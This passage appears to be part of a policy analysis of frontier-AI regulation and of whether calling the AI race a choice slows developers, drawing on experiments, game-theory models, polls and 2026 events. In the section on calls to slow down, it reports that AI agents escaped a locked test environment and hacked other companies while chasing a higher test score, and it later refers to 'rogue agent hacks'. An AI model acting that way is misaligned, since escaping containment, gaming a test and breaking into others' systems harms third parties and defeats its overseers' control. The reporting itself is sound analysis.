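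| Data centre moratorium (bill) | Prohibitive | Congress | None | Construction stays halted. |
| OpenAI's plan | Prohibitive during the evaluation, then permissive | Nobody at CAISI can block a release | A period set by law | Release goes ahead after the deadline. |
| Anthropic's June framework | Permissive | An agency, possibly through a court | None for the agency | Release goes ahead. |
| Amodei's waiting period | Prohibitive during the wait, then permissive | A regulator with the power to block | 60 to 90 days | The model may help to build the next one. |

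Rules described as "permissive" give officials very different degrees of control. The AI Office can demand a developer's documents and fine it, while the agencies that run the voluntary US framework can do neither under the June order. A US agency may say nothing about a model because the developer never told it the model existed, whereas the AI Office is more likely to know about the model and to have decided against acting or not finished its work.

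### A model with ambiguous test results

Suppose a US developer plans to release a model on 1 May. In the developer's tests, the model broke into three of ten simulated company networks, compared with two of ten for the previous model. The difference could be due to chance, but the testers suspect the new model would do better with more time. The developer believes its safeguards would stop most attackers, but an outside evaluator is unsure.

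Under the June 2026 order, the developer can ask the government whether the model is a covered frontier model and can offer it for testing. The developer can release the model on 1 May whether officials find the results worrying, find them reassuring or have not reached a view. Officials who wanted to stop the release would need to use another legal power, as the Commerce Department did in June, and would have to act on weak evidence.

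Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would have to submit the model to CAISI. If the law allowed CAISI 45 days, the developer could submit the model in mid-March and still keep its release date. CAISI might run more tests and recommend that the model refuse certain requests. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but it could reject the recommendation. If CAISI needed 60 days to resolve the doubt, the developer could still release the model after 45. The plan would give the public better information about the uncertainty but leave the decision to the company.

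Under Anthropic's framework, the developer would publish its test results with the release. The evaluator reviews the developer's periodic risk report, so its verdict on the new model could come months after 1 May. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, the agency could seek a fine or a ban on further models, and in an extreme case limits on the new model. If the evaluator wrote only that it could not rule out such a risk, there would probably be no violation, and an agency barred from using its own judgement could do nothing. If the evaluator blamed its uncertainty on too little time or access, the agency would have other grounds to act, because inadequate access is itself a violation.

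## Whether calling the AI race a choice changes what the racers do

Current rules leave AI developers largely free to set their own pace, so much depends on how they and their governments think about the race. This section examines the claim that people will race less if they see continued racing as their own decision rather than as inevitable. If the claim is true, a developer that thinks it has a choice should race less than one that doesn't, given the same rivals, information and incentives. A developer slowing down because a rival slowed first or a law changed is not evidence for the claim.

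Calling the AI race a choice could affect some groups more than others. Members of the public do not train models, but they may demand limits once they stop thinking of the race as inevitable. Telling officials that inaction is also a decision might counteract omission bias. Developers are already acting, so they have no omission to notice, although they may believe they have no alternative.

### Inevitability and rivalry

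*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often treated the technology as unstoppable, and some senators agreed. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and knew that experts had called for a pause, but he argued that a pause was not feasible. The paper adds that this belief makes a legislator's job easier, because someone who thinks AI cannot be slowed does not have to consider whether to slow it.

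People can believe that a technology is coming and still think that how fast it develops is a choice. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. By the autumn he was asking for slower development.

Talk of a race with China is a different kind of argument because it presents speed as necessary rather than unavoidable. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Transformer accepts that some people who describe AI as a race believe it is one, while others want government contracts or looser regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the idea of an arms race has weakened both domestic rules and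 international coordination. But it is hard to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the rivalry they describe, since governments in a real race might deregulate even if nobody called it a race.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe move advanced a player one step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine rounds.

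The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players received 50 each. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of her moves that were Unsafe times a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. A winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60 percent version had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race faced no such risk.

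The table applies these rules to a game of nine rounds and gives a player's expected earnings.

| How the two play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe. | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always play Unsafe. | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| She plays Unsafe once and her rival never does. | 109 | 103 | 99 |

In the 60 and 90 percent versions, both players do much better if they always play Safe than if they always play Unsafe. But each can gain by playing Unsafe once, because that wins the whole prize at little risk. In the 10 percent version, two players who always play Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always play Safe, so playing Unsafe in that version need not be a mistake.

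Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected fewer Unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average share of Unsafe moves was 55.8 percent in the 60 percent version and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent version.

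They then added the 10 percent version, in which the share was 64 percent. The difference from the other two was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not after adjusting for players' backgrounds and earlier moves. The groups also differed in other ways. South Africans were 69 percent of players in the 10 percent version but only 23 percent in the 60 percent version.

The main findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the simpler statistical models, the odds of Unsafe play were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, equivalent to going from a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to about 70 percent. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

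The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although the paper takes its title from that effect. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one of the two fullest models (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of being behind was in the opposite direction. None of these results establishes cause, because what happened earlier in a game influences both a player's position and her next move.

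The experiment counts against the simplest version of the claim. The game had no default, so players had to pick one of two labelled options in every round, and they still picked Unsafe more than half the time. In the button and timer experiments, a visible choice mattered because other people could judge it, but nobody was judging these players.

However, the experiment did not test this claim, because every participant read the same description of a race for supremacy. A setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk. People who will gamble with their own £2 may be less willing to gamble with strangers' safety, and reminding them that they have a choice might affect them more when strangers could be hurt.

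Researchers could adapt the game to test the claim directly. They could tell half the players, chosen at random, that competition leaves companies no choice, and tell the other half that each company decides its own speed. They could also make each setback reduce a donation to charity, and let some pairs make binding promises to play Safe. If the wording affected only the pairs who could make promises, it would probably be changing how much players trust each other rather than how responsible they feel.

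### When racing is a rational response

Racing is not a bias if it best serves the racer's goals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when this is true for two countries that could build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at virtually all economically relevant tasks. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which also funded Han's work on the race experiment. The institute campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The paper's choice of assumptions therefore deserves more scrutiny than its algebra, which readers can check.

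In this model, each country either races or pauses. Racing improves its chance of winning but carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Pausing means developing slowly and carefully rather than stopping permanently, so a country that pauses can still win, later and safely. A safe win is worth 1. The winner's advantage, *W*, is 1 if the loser gets nothing and less if the loser shares some of the benefits. Both countries lose *C* in a catastrophe.

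Let *R* be the rival's chance of winning if both countries behave in the same way, and let *B* be 0.15 divided by a measure of uncertainty about who would win. A country whose rival is pausing should pause too if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *R* − 1

It should pause even if its rival is racing when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × *R* − 1

These thresholds produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds. The last column shows the formulas' results for a contest in which the loser gets nothing and uncertainty is low (0.1).

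| World | What the countries do | Cost of catastrophe, *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Both race, whatever they expect the other to do. | Below 1.6 for equal rivals |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race. | 1.6 to 8.9 for equal rivals |
| Safe harmony | Both pause, whatever they expect the other to do. | Above 8.9 for equal rivals |
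| Subversion | The leading country pauses and the other races. | 1.4 to 3.6 if the leader has an 88% chance of winning |

The next table gives the expected value of each decision for one of two equal rivals, first if a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, and then if it is three times as bad.

| Cost of catastrophe | Decision | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1 | Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
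| *C* = 1 | Race | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| *C* = 3 | Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| *C* = 3 | Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

When *C* is 1, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer a joint pause (0.50 each) to a joint race (0.28 each). This is a prisoner's dilemma. A president who accepted that racing was a choice would still have no selfish reason to stop. An enforceable agreement could help, because it would remove the option of racing while the other side paused.

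When *C* is 3, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48 percent likely to pause, so a change of language could matter. Suppose each government puts the other's chance of pausing at 40 percent, so both race. If both then said publicly that they could stop and would stop together, and each raised its estimate to 55 percent, both would pause. Talk of inevitability could have the opposite effect by persuading each side that the other will never stop. But one government's private change of mind would achieve nothing, and a public statement would work only if the rival believed it.

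Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, while the title of an essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, rejects that description. The disagreement is partly about how bad a catastrophe would be and how much the winner would gain, which are separate questions from whether people are choosing.

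Changing the stakes may influence the racers more than changing the language. If the loser kept 30 percent of the benefits, the two thresholds for equal rivals would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If it were less certain who would win (0.2 instead of 0.1), they would fall to 0.8 and 2.2. A believable promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore give both sides reason to leave a race they would otherwise have reason to run.

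Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see a loss of control as harmful, which would make a joint pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, a 2023 summit in Britain and President Biden's order on AI safety from the same year. This evidence is one-sided. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 refers to American dominance. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once, whereas real governments face elections and can change course.

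Tan takes a bleaker view in *The Suicide Region*. Standard investment theory predicts that people will delay a very uncertain project to keep their options open. Yet the United States and China have sped up AI development while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a pre-emption game, in which the fear of being second outweighs the value of waiting.

#### Companies that would rather nobody won

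*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies, instead of countries, competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies join, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

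When enough companies are racing to build AGI, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose a company that builds AGI has an 80 percent chance of gaining 15 and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster in which every company loses 100. The expected value of building it is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 100 = −8. If a rival builds it with the same risk, the company expects to lose 20. It would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be the builder. Its managers may fully understand that they are making a choice.

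The model does give a single company some influence. If the company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work. A promise alone may not convince them, since in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause that it had made in 2023. Inspections or penalties would make such a promise more believable than a statement that the company feels responsible for its decisions would.

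In this model, restricting computing power does not always make the race safer. More resources always bring AGI sooner, and they make disaster more likely when many companies are racing. But when there are few, the companies may also spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the risk of disaster.

### Messages tested on the public

No published experiment appears to compare describing the AI race as a choice with describing it as inevitable. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the closest one, a survey experiment published in 2019. Every respondent read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short articles. The first urged America to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. The third also warned of war but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for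 the good of all people.

Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed opinions. Agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27 percent among people who read it, according to GovAI. The Hawking article warned of the same danger without a clear effect, so the result may depend on who delivers the warning or how. None of the articles suggested that the race was a choice or that it was inevitable. Of those who wanted cooperation with China, 29 percent also wanted more investment in military AI, which means many people saw no conflict between the two.

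A larger project by the FrameWorks Institute, a US organisation that studies public communication, looked at whether people see AI as something humans control. It included three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, according to the institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Explaining how people choose the data, design the programs and interpret the results made participants less likely to think that AI runs without humans. In focus groups, a plain definition of AI as a computer process seemed to make people feel that humans could decide how to use it.

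These messages were about bias in AI, not racing, and the result may not help campaigners who want a slowdown. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that telling people AI has no human awareness reassured some who had feared it would take over. Someone who comes to see AI as a controllable tool might feel more able to demand limits but less worried about what happens without them. Laurin's work on speed limits suggests that people who stop believing a race is inevitable may also stop finding reasons to like it.

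Opinion polls suggest that many Americans are already open to slower AI development. In a February 2026 Pew poll cited in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of voters in an April survey preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But the public also cares about winning. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's description of a race for dominance. In a June survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), only 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI.

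Poll answers depend heavily on the question, and agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. Describing the race differently would affect developers through public opinion only if voters cared enough to influence a legislature and the legislature then overcame its own vetoes.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, many people who work on the most powerful models began saying that they might need to slow down. That makes the year a rough test of whether calling the race a choice changes what the racers do, although there is no control group.

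On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' report on the prisoner's dilemma. He later said that society might need time to adapt and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

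A week later, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi endorsed the request and stressed that it was for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, went further, saying in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

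*AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December 2026, reports that Amodei called for a slowdown in September and that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. By then, the heads of four competing developers had said publicly that the pace could change.

#### How governments and courts responded

The Trump administration had long argued that international AI governance would weaken the United States against China, though The Next Web thought this position might be softening as models began to find and exploit real security holes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported in mid-July that officials promoted deregulation in public but privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. They had already intervened twice that summer, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both interventions came before the employees' statement,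 and Axios attributes them to fears about cyberattacks, so officials seem to have been responding to a danger rather than to a new description of their role.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* noted in 2025 that China's position paper on AI governance supports responsible development in general but warns against any framework that might contain the country's progress. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That suggests some people in Beijing now give more weight to catastrophe, but the essay did not offer to slow down.

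The calls also created a legal risk. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Companies facing a trust problem need to reassure one another, and a suit like this makes that riskier. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

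#### What the developers did

Some developers did slow parts of their work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's pause on 2 September. In November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its 14-day wait.

However, developers kept releasing new models. Meta introduced its most capable models on 12 October, and Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Releases are an imperfect measure of racing, because a company may finish training a model months before releasing it. Nobody can observe how fast the developers would have moved if their leaders had said nothing.

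The timing makes it hard to credit the new language for the pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after security failures, which could have caused both the pauses and the calls. A company whose models have just broken into other companies' computers has reasons to stop and investigate, however it describes the race. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence that the language matters, because no law required it. But only one company delayed, for a matter of weeks, and it had been unusually willing to talk about these risks for years.

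Most of the calls were also conditional. The employees asked for government tools and an international effort, and Amodei asked for legislation. People would behave this way if they already knew they had a choice but did not want to slow down alone. UChicago Harris makes a similar point about executives who ask for regulation while investing billions in development. Common rules would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

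A less flattering explanation is that the leading companies want rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in December. Executives would ask for rules under either explanation, so we cannot tell from the requests alone which is right. Better evidence would be whether the companies supported rules that cost them more than they cost their competitors, such as limits that apply only to the largest developers.

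### The critics' case

Many critics accept that racing is a choice and think it is the right one. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Roussel and colleagues quote, argued that a ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed out that the head of China's Alibaba had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This was in September 2025, about a month before the Future of Life Institute called for a ban. If he is right about China's intentions, an American government that took responsibility for its decisions would have a reason to go faster.

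Others think a slowdown would put too much power in too few hands. On the day the employees published their statement, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" to prevent a handful of companies and governments from controlling the future, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Sacks objects to bureaucracy. He says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Fortune responds in the headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

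Calling the race a choice can also exaggerate how much any one person controls. Amodei can slow Anthropic, but he cannot stop Meta or a laboratory in China. If campaigners tell a developer that the race is its choice, it can truthfully answer that it chooses only its own part. That answer is weaker when rivals are hurrying because the developer's own speed frightens them. In the laboratory game, players tended to respond to an Unsafe move with one of their own, so a player who said she was only keeping up was often also giving her rival a reason to play Unsafe.
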